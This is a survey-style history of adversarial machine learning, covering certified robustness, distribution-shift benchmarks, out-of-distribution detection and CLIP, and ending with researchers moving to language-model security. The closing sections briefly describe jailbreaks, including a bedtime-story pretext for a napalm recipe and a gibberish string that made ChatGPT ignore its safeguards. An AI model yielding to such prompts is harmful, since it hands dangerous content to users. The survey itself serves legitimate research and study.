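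Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the independence assumption. They proved that if noise guarantees a fixed L-infinity radius for every base classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixel values. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in large enough images the noise obscures the content. Dividing the L2 radius by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, extended the limit to noise that varies from image to image, if the certificate uses only the vote shares.

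Yang and colleagues pointed out that certificates could avoid the limit by using more information about the base classifier. One existing method did so but was 100 times slower. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) adds the vote shares under a second kind of noise, an approach that *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes as a possible solution.

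These theorems describe what happens as images grow, but smoothing still did well on small images with small budgets. Blum and colleagues compared published results for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. The methods in the last two rows use bound propagation.

| Method | Certified accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with TRADES training | 62.6 | 78.8 |
| Smoothing with PGD training | 60.8 | 82.1 |
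| CROWN-IBP | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Interval bound propagation | 50.0 | 70.2 |

Smoothing is much harder at the leaderboard's budget of 8/255. The required L2 radius is 1.74, so with noise of 0.5 the base classifier would have to give the same answer on 99.975% of noisy copies.

It is less clear whether L2 guarantees also weaken in large images. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2021 theorem as evidence that they do, because the theorem's upper limit on the certified radius contains a factor of 1/√d. But the limit also contains the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ball's radius grows with √d, so the two factors roughly cancel. Cohen and colleagues also noted that high-resolution images remain recognisable under more noise, which allows a larger σ and a larger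 certified radius.

### Interval and linear bounds

Bound propagation follows the possible values of every neuron through the network. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, each pixel value starts with a range from x − ε to x + ε. Let m be the list of midpoints of these ranges and r the list of their half-widths. A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b changes them to

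m′ = W m + b  and  r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the same weights without their minus signs. Most networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the method applies it to both ends of each range. The image is certified if, after the last layer, the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class. All this takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

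Interval bounds take little computation but are loose. Suppose two neurons both pass on a value x, known to within 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two inputs as unrelated and gives bounds of ±0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so interval bounds can certify little about a network trained in the ordinary way.

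Linear relaxations keep track of how neurons depend on each other. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the previous layer. Substituting these functions backwards, layer by layer, gives bounds on the final scores in terms of the original pixels. In the subtraction example, the two copies of x now cancel exactly.

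A ReLU causes no error if its input is always positive or always negative. If the input z can range from −1 to 3, CROWN uses the straight line 0.75(z + 1) as the upper bound, which touches the ReLU at both ends of the range. At z = 0 the line gives 0.75, although the true output is 0. The lower bound is z, or zero if the negative part of the range is longer. These bounds are much tighter than interval bounds, but the remaining errors add up in deep networks.

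### Exact answers by branch and bound

Branch-and-bound search removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier picks a ReLU whose input may have either sign and treats the negative and positive inputs separately. In each case that ReLU is exactly linear, so the bounds become tighter. If the bounds prove that the classifier's answer can't change, the verifier is done with that case. If it finds an adversarial example, the search ends. Otherwise it splits another neuron. With 50 undecided neurons there could be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, cases, although good bounds eliminate most branches early. Other exact methods use general-purpose solvers for logic or integer programming.

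In 2019 Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 neuron outputs, and that even those networks needed special training that limited what they could learn. Later tools such as αβ-CROWN ran branch and bound on graphics cards. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight exact verifiers available by 2022, including leading entrants to VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, with an L-infinity budget of 0.012, or about 3/255. Three tools that ran on graphics cards together proved robustness in 2,180 of 2,500 problems with ReLU networks for handwritten digits. They proved it in only 102 of 2,500 problems with CIFAR-10 networks, mostly because the network was not robust, which they showed in another 2,262.

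### Training networks to be provable

Certified training makes proofs easier by including the bounds in the training loss. Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to compute worst-case scores for each training image, with the correct class at its lowest possible score and all other classes at their highest. They then minimised

κ · loss(actual scores, y) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores, y)

Training started with κ at 1 and the budget ε at zero, then κ gradually fell to one half while ε rose to its full size. This schedule matters because interval bounds are very loose at first, and *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training on them alone often fails altogether.

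On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues raised certified accuracy from the previous best of 21.8% to 32.0%. They checked the trained networks with an exact solver. If it ran out of time on an image, they used a linear relaxation of the problem, and if that also ran out of time, they counted the image as a failure. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they reached a certified accuracy of only 6.1%, even with a budget of 1/255.

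Surprisingly, the loosest bounds worked best. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same network to classify handwritten digits with several kinds of bounds. Certified accuracy was 86.8% with intervals, 70.2% with CROWN and 69.8% with DeepZ, another linear relaxation. A perfect training procedure would do at least as well with strictly tighter bounds, so they looked for features of the tighter bounds that make training harder.

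One such feature is that CROWN's bounds can jump. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is an adjustable constant. If w is slightly below zero, the negative part of the input range is longer, and CROWN's lower bound on the output is 0. If w is slightly above zero, CROWN switches to its other bounding line, and the lower bound drops to about −1, although the neuron has barely changed. The gradient does not reflect this drop. DeepZ has no such jumps, but its bounds depend on the weights in such complicated ways that training tends to get stuck. Interval bounds avoid both problems. Jovanović and colleagues tried modifying the tighter bounds to remove these defects, but fixing one often made another worse, and no version outperformed interval bounds.

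A second explanation is that networks adapt to the bounds used to train them. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, found that interval training makes a network's interval bounds much tighter, while methods that don't use intervals have no such effect. Training can also combine interval bounds with a tighter linear relaxation. CROWN-IBP, introduced in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, does this and often performs better than intervals alone.

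### The gap between proof and attack

Certified accuracy was still far below accuracy under attack in 2022. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% accuracy in 2018. Mądry's model, published a year earlier, later scored 44.0% under AutoAttack, and by 2021 the best adversarially trained models reached 66% under attack. Verifiers could certify few of these models' answers, because adversarial training does nothing to keep the verifiers' bounds tight. Certified training keeps them tight but lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues noted that one such method had pushed many of a network's weights to zero.

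## Shifted and unfamiliar images, 2016 to 2022

Image classifiers also fail when nobody attacks them. In 2019 researchers collected new test photographs for ImageNet by repeating the steps that had produced the old ones, and the classifiers they tested lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. Researchers proposed many training methods to prevent such losses, but most did no better than ordinary training. The largest gains came in 2021 from CLIP, a model trained on a far larger and more varied set of images. Other researchers worked on detecting images of classes absent from a classifier's training data, so that it could return no label.

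### Corrupted photographs and a second ImageNet test

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered ImageNet's test photographs by computer in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog, camera noise and heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption comes in five strengths, so their benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 versions of the test. The corruption error of a network f under corruption c is its total error over the five strengths, divided by AlexNet's:

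CE(f, c) = [ sum over s of error(f, c, s) ] / [ sum over s of error(AlexNet, c, s) ]

The division makes the corruptions comparable, since fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. AlexNet's score, averaged over all 15 corruptions and written as a percentage, is 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but its error on clean images was also lower, at 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that corruption caused, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

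Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Earlier experiments had found that a network trained on one kind of blur did not learn to handle other kinds, so a network that scored well on corruptions it had trained on might still do poorly on new ones.

Unlike corruptions, many of the changes a classifier encounters in use are not easy to define. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on new photographs chosen to be as similar to the old ones as they could manage. They took candidates from Flickr, which had supplied much of ImageNet, and kept to uploads from about the same period. They then paid online workers to pick out the pictures showing each class, using instructions close to the original ones. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs. The best model's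 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

One possible cause was that researchers had spent years tuning their models against the same test images. In that case, recent models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The ranking of the models barely changed, and their accuracies followed a straight line:

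new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each additional point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. Chance could not explain the drop between the tests, since sampling error for 10,000 images is about one point.

The most likely cause of the drop was a difference in how the workers had selected the images. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of workers had accepted each picture and built three test sets from the same candidates. Compared with accuracy on the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with an average acceptance rate of 73%, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%. All three sets had correct labels, but accuracy varied by 14 points between them, about the same as the gap between the best and worst networks when AlexNet and similar models are excluded. Acceptance rates do not fully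 explain the drop, because the original images had a rate of 71%, close to that of the hardest new set. Recht and colleagues also could not say what made the new pictures harder.

They also built a new CIFAR-10 test set, on which accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. People did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for the models. A standard adversarially trained network lost almost exactly as much accuracy as its clean accuracy predicted, so adversarial training gave no protection against this shift.

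### Hospitals, camera traps and specialised training

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets in which the shift came from a real application. In one task, a classifier decides whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour, using slides from hospitals that stain and scan them differently. A network had 93.2% accuracy on new slides from the hospitals in its training data, but only 70.3% on slides from another hospital, where guessing would give 50%.

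The camera-trap task is to identify animals from 182 species in photographs taken by automatic cameras in the wild. The test cameras differ from the training cameras in angle, lighting, background and mix of animals. The score, macro F1, combines missed animals and false identifications into one number for each species, then averages these numbers so that rare species count as much as common ones. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 with familiar cameras to 31.0 with new ones, although the training data covered more than 200 cameras.

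For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose datasets where the shift caused large drops in performance and left out others where it did little harm, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places. WILDS therefore does not measure how often a change of setting causes a large drop.

Each example in the WILDS training data is labelled with the hospital, camera or region it came from. Some training methods use these labels to try to learn patterns that hold across all sources. CORAL penalises a network if the averages and correlations of its internal features differ between sources. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same final classifier works best for every source. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever source currently has the highest loss. Koh and colleagues compared all three with plain training, which minimises the average loss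 and ignores the sources.

| Task and score on the shifted test | Plain training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital (accuracy, %) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals, new cameras (macro F1) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Satellite images, worst region (accuracy, %) | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic online comments, worst group (accuracy, %) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

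The hospital scores varied by six to eight points between runs, so the differences there mean little. The only large improvement was on the text task, where the worst-served groups were a minority of the training data and the methods gave them more weight.

Papers proposing such methods had usually reported improvements over plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that differences in networks, tuning and datasets had made these comparisons unreliable. They built a common test, DomainBed, to compare plain training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings using held-out images from the training sources, plain training averaged 67.0% on unseen sources and the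 best specialised method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. With two other ways of choosing settings, no method beat plain training by more than one point on average either. Their plain training also outperformed the best published results on four standard datasets, which they attributed to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning.

The way hyperparameters were chosen could decide whether a method seemed to work. "Invariant Risk Minimization" introduced a dataset of coloured handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem its method, IRM, addressed. Colour helps to predict the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes in the test data. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose hyperparameters using labelled images from the test source, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy and plain training 58.5%. When they chose them without those images, IRM reached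 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. Anyone preparing a classifier for unknown conditions has no such labels, so IRM's advantage would be hard to obtain in practice.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned some of the tests, but did not conclude that specialised methods can never work. They asked why a network trained only on photographs should be able to classify cartoons, when anyone who needed that could label a few cartoons. Learning from the new setting can help, even without labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) describes training a network further on its own predictions for unlabelled images from that setting. This improved results on the hospital task, but not on WILDS's satellite or cell images, possibly because those test sets mix images from many sources.

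### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found appears in many other datasets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted tests. A straight line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% for 162 models of satellite images. In the CIFAR-10 tests, decades-old methods such as logistic regression lay on the same line as modern networks. Longer training, different settings or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not above it.

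The fit is best on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the function that also appears in the certified radius of randomized smoothing. Recht and colleagues gave a simple model that would produce such lines. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a classifier of skill s gets it right with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over the images gives

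Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

A new test set changes μ and σ but not each classifier's skill s, so the converted accuracies on the two tests fall on a straight line. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. With a loss of 0.35, for example, AlexNet's 56.5% on ImageNet should become 42.6%, and the best model's 82.9% should become 72.6%. The measured values were 44.0% and 72.2%. Recht and colleagues offered the model only as an illustration, and its good fit does not show that each image has a single difficulty.

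Not all shifts follow a line. In the hospital task, Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had between about 50% and 95% on the new one. The correlation was also weak for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, and Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse it. Where the line does hold, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which pairs of networks agree with each other follows nearly the same line as their accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can use it to estimate accuracy in a new setting.

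The line also changes what counts as evidence of robustness. A more accurate model usually does better on shifted images as well, so a higher score there does not show that a new method made it more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the shifted test − β( accuracy of f on the standard test )

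where β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy would have. Take CLIP, which scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. The line from Recht and colleagues predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4%, so CLIP's effective robustness is 70.1 − 64.4 = 5.7 points. A conventional network, ResNet-101, had the same ImageNet accuracy but scored 64.3% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness is about zero.

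A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both the original and the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is added to the same model. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test that counted a model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames. But ResNet-50 networks averaged 8.5 points lower accuracy on this test with adversarial training than without it.

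Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Methods that helped with artificial corruptions or attacks usually gave little or no benefit on unaltered photographs from new sources. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several such shifts, and most of these gains were small. One network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness. Size alone was not enough, since two networks trained on Google's collection of 300 million images scored 1.1 and −0.2.

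### Detecting unfamiliar images

In the tests so far, every image belongs to a class the classifier knows. An out-of-distribution detector handles images that don't. It gives each image a score for how normal it seems and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. Researchers usually compare detectors with two measures:

- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen normal image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector.
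- FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector lets through when the threshold lets through 95% of normal images. Lower is better.

Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar images are, but a detector's usefulness does. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and a detector passes 95% of normal images and catches 70% of unfamiliar ones, which is an FPR95 of 30%. It raises 70 correct alarms and 495 false ones (5% of the 9,900 normal images), so only 12% of its alarms are correct, and it still misses 30 unfamiliar images. If half the images were unfamiliar, 93% of its alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct in the original case, it would have to flag only 0.7% of normal images while still catching 70 unfamiliar ones.

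Hendrycks and Gimpel set the starting point for this research in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They scored each image by the probability that the classifier gives to its most likely class, which required no additional training. This probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for normal ones, so it is useful for ranking them. The number is misleading on its own because classifiers can be very confident about unfamiliar images, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found with random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reused existing datasets as sources of unfamiliar images, which made detectors easy to compare. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the baseline as hard to beat consistently.

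One weakness of this score is that converting class scores to probabilities keeps only the differences between them. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the scores 11, 7 and 7, and another the scores 5, 1 and 1. The top probability is 96.5% for both, although the second image matched every class less well. The energy score keeps this information:

S(x) = log( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K) )

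Here z₁ to z_K are the class scores. The formula gives 11.04 for the first image and 5.04 for the second. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), the formula reduced average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% without retraining the classifier, and its AUROC was 91.9%. It still accepted about a third of the unfamiliar images, so it would perform much like the detector in the example above.

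Other detectors use the features that a network computes just before its final layer. For each known class c, the Mahalanobis detector records the average feature vector μ_c of the training images, together with a matrix Σ of how the features vary around these averages. It then measures how far a new image's features h lie from the nearest class:

distance(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

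Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal images hardly vary. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) calls this detector state of the art, along with the softmax baseline and ODIN, a refinement of that baseline. Which score works best depends on the data. On the health datasets in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), the energy scores of normal and unfamiliar inputs mostly overlapped, and feature distances worked better.

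Outlier exposure changes the training itself. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) describes adding a large set of unrelated images x′ to the training data and minimising

loss(f(x), y) + λ · outlier loss(f(x′))

For a classifier, the second term is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes, so the network learns to give low-confidence predictions on the unrelated images. The weight λ sets the importance of this term relative to ordinary accuracy. The test outliers were of different kinds from those used in training, and this training still improved detection. Adding a similar training step to the energy score reduced its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 5.2 points below that of outlier exposure.

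These results may overstate how well detectors recognise new classes. Images from another dataset often differ in style and quality as well as in content, so a detector can succeed by responding to the style. Researchers later built stricter tests.

### CLIP and the role of training data

OpenAI released CLIP in early 2021 with the paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two networks, one that turns images into lists of numbers and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text, so that each image's numbers matched those of its own text better than those of other texts. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the best match. It can therefore be tested on ImageNet "zero-shot", meaning without training on ImageNet's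 labelled images.

OpenAI's announcement of CLIP compared the model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) then measured CLIP after further training on ImageNet. The first column of figures comes from OpenAI and the others from Wortsman and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, fine-tuned | CLIP, averaged weights |
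|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 37.7 | 88.9 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and places) | 32.6 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 2.7 | 77.2 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
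| Average of the five shifted tests | 32.5 | 73.3 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

No earlier method had come close to these gains. The comparison on ImageNet-A is unfair to ResNet-101, however, because that test includes only images that a very similar network had misclassified. CLIP's advantage on the other four tests does not have this problem.

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by ten points but lowered its average accuracy on the shifted tests by almost five. Retraining only the final layer raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered accuracy under shift slightly. These losses were hard to detect from ImageNet accuracy alone. In one comparison by Wortsman and colleagues, models trained with two different learning rates were within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but differed by as much as eight points under shift.

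Their remedy, WiSE-FT, takes the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and averages them:

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

With α at one half, the averaged model did better than the fine-tuned one on ImageNet and on all five shifted tests, and it takes no more computation to run. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally gives a network that is no better than guessing. Here, fine-tuning started from the original weights, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights, but they did not settle why.

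CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that the cause of its robustness was unclear. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, their variety, learning from text, using text prompts at test time, and the loss function. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images alone, since training on a random subset of a dataset moves a model along the usual line without changing its effective robustness.

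To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on these images with their text, in the same way as CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both followed the usual ImageNet line, so learning from text had added no robustness. They then trained a network on 15 million varied Flickr images without text, and afterwards taught it the ImageNet classes using labels found by searching the captions for class names. With no language model involved, it was about as accurate as a model trained on the same collection with CLIP's method.

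Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images caused almost all the robustness. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on hundreds of millions of unlabelled web images. The evidence comes from models much weaker than OpenAI's, and the best one trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. It also does not show which kinds of variety matter. Still, it agrees with what Taori and colleagues had found before CLIP existed. The large improvement in robustness had come from data, after years of work on algorithms.

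Robustness that comes from training data is limited by what the data contain. Without fine-tuning, CLIP had less than 30% accuracy on the satellite and camera-trap tasks from WILDS, and *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reported that its advantage was mostly confined to natural shifts. In the CLIP paper, the model scored only 88% on handwritten digits, below a basic linear classifier trained on raw pixels. CLIP's developers found almost no similar images in the training set. They concluded that CLIP did little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and mostly avoided it by training on so many kinds of images that few would be unfamiliar.

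## The move of attention to language models from late 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and over the next few years many researchers who had attacked and defended image classifiers turned to language models. Progress on making image classifiers robust had been slow, and critics had long argued that few real attackers behaved as the papers assumed. Language models gave researchers a target that the public used every day, and AI companies and new safety organisations offered jobs studying it. The total number of papers on adversarial attacks did not fall, but by August 2026 only about a tenth of them concerned image classifiers.

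### Slow progress on a simple problem

In a talk to AI alignment researchers from about 2024, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break many published defences, said that after ten years and more than 9,000 papers, researchers still couldn't stop a classifier from mistaking a slightly altered picture of a cat for guacamole. He said that in 2020 the best robustness scores on CIFAR-10 had seemed on course to reach about 90% by the time of the talk, but they had levelled off. On the public leaderboard, the best model of 2021 scored less than a point higher than the best of 2020, and an attacker could still fool it on one image in three.

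Weak evaluations also kept appearing. Carlini found one in a defence published that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The defended classifier got 92% of CIFAR-10 images right. Under the attack supplied with its code, accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%, which suggested that the attack was changing the images in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the direction by editing one character, and accuracy fell to 5%.

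Many of the papers also added little to earlier ones. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected published defences to test whether language models could break them. They found dozens of variants of adversarial training whose differences in training details would not matter to an attacker. They narrowed the collection to 211 papers with public code and distinct methods, but could run the code from only 46, mostly because the rest relied on outdated software or lacked instructions.

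Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) also concluded that most defences were flawed and had contributed "little measurable progress". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, called robustness to small perturbations largely unsolved, even though the problem had a clear goal, a fixed limit on perturbation size and a simple score. Carlini co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent of the talk. Both groups used the history of image classifiers to warn researchers about language models, which gave them a reason to stress the failures.

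### The criticism that few attackers work this way

Slow progress would have mattered less if nobody had expected this research to improve security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice. They found no convincing example. The attackers they did find had much more freedom:

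- Someone streaming a boxing match illegally has to get past a copyright filter, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, since the viewers will put up with it.
- Someone banned from a building can wear any disguise that fools the face-recognition cameras and doesn't make the guards suspicious.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can design the image from scratch.
- A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

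The most common example in the research was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

Gilmer and colleagues also questioned whether the usual norms measure what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values by a large amount, but hardly anyone will see the difference. An image that looks almost identical to the original can be at the same L2 distance from it as one that looks badly distorted.

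They then tested Mądry's network for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. Their attack left the digit and the pixels next to it alone but could change the rest of the background freely. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy under this attack was 0%. Another attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed no access to the network's weights and typically found an error within six tries.

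A defence may help an attacker in some cases. Gilmer and colleagues described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for a mistake. Mądry's defended CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for the same design with ordinary training, so this attack would succeed about 2.6 times as often against the defended network.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with this part of the argument and added a section explaining why. For security, Goodfellow wrote, it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it, so the choice of model should depend on how often attackers are likely to appear. If attackers supply a share p of the images, overall accuracy is

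(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy

Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under attack, compared with 95.2% and approximately 0% for the ordinary network. The defended network is therefore more accurate overall only if attackers supply more than about 15% of the images. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a published comparison for another defence, where the threshold was 7.1%. Spam filters may well face attacks at that rate, but most image classifiers probably don't.

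### The reply that it is a necessary first test

Defenders of this research usually replied, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2019, that robustness to small-norm changes is a minimum requirement. Croce and colleagues called it necessary but not sufficient when they launched RobustBench. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022), Carlini accepted much of the criticism, agreeing that real attackers can make large changes or invent a new input, and that researchers had made little progress on better measures of distance. Carlini studied small changes because they are harder for the attacker, so anyone who can fool a model with them can also fool it when given more freedom.

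In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defended the small-norm threat model as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. But they acknowledged that companies were deploying vulnerable models anyway, and that few had adopted certified defences.

This reply justifies using small-norm attacks to expose weak models, but a model that withstands them may still be unsafe against the attackers Gilmer and colleagues described, as the experiment with digits showed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small changes as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues reported that by 2018 the best solutions came from training directly on the toy problem and did not seem to carry over.

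Researchers could conclude from this history that they should stop working on toy problems and study real attacks. Rando and colleagues also saw value in studying real attacks, but argued that researchers who can't solve a carefully defined problem have little hope of solving a vaguer one.

### ChatGPT and a target with real attackers

With language models, researchers no longer had to imagine an attacker, because people soon found jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. In one of Carlini's examples, a user asks for a napalm recipe by claiming that their mother used to read it to them at bedtime. Gilmer and colleagues would call this user an unconstrained attacker, one who can type anything, whether or not it resembles an ordinary question. Researchers could also test jailbreaks on the same products the public used.

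Rando and colleagues think language models pose problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier ones. A program can check whether a classifier's label is wrong, but there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. They accept that showing how to attack a real system can be valuable, and they discuss the view that the field had moved from toy problems to real security, which would answer much of the 2018 criticism. Carlini gave the alignment researchers a similar warning about the difficulty and advised them to avoid any problem that would require solving adversarial examples first.

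Some researchers saw attacks on language models as a continuation of attacks on earlier systems. In 2023 Mangal and colleagues illustrated a paper on certified classifiers with three attacks: an altered panda photograph, a doctored voice command and a string of gibberish that got ChatGPT to ignore its safeguards. People who knew how to attack image classifiers already had some of the skills needed for the work on language models.

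ChatGPT's release does not fully explain the move. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 papers on models for tabular data, found that publications in that area rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off, about a year before ChatGPT came out. The review suggests that interest in large general-purpose models may have drawn researchers away, but offers no direct evidence.

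### Where some of the researchers went

Carlini announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) gave restrictions on publishing as the main reason for leaving, since getting papers approved had become much harder over several years. Carlini chose Anthropic mainly for the chance to influence the design of large models before their release, and initially planned to stay for a year and continue research on adversarial machine learning. Carlini had also considered starting a security nonprofit, and several potential funders were interested, which suggests that some money was available for such work.

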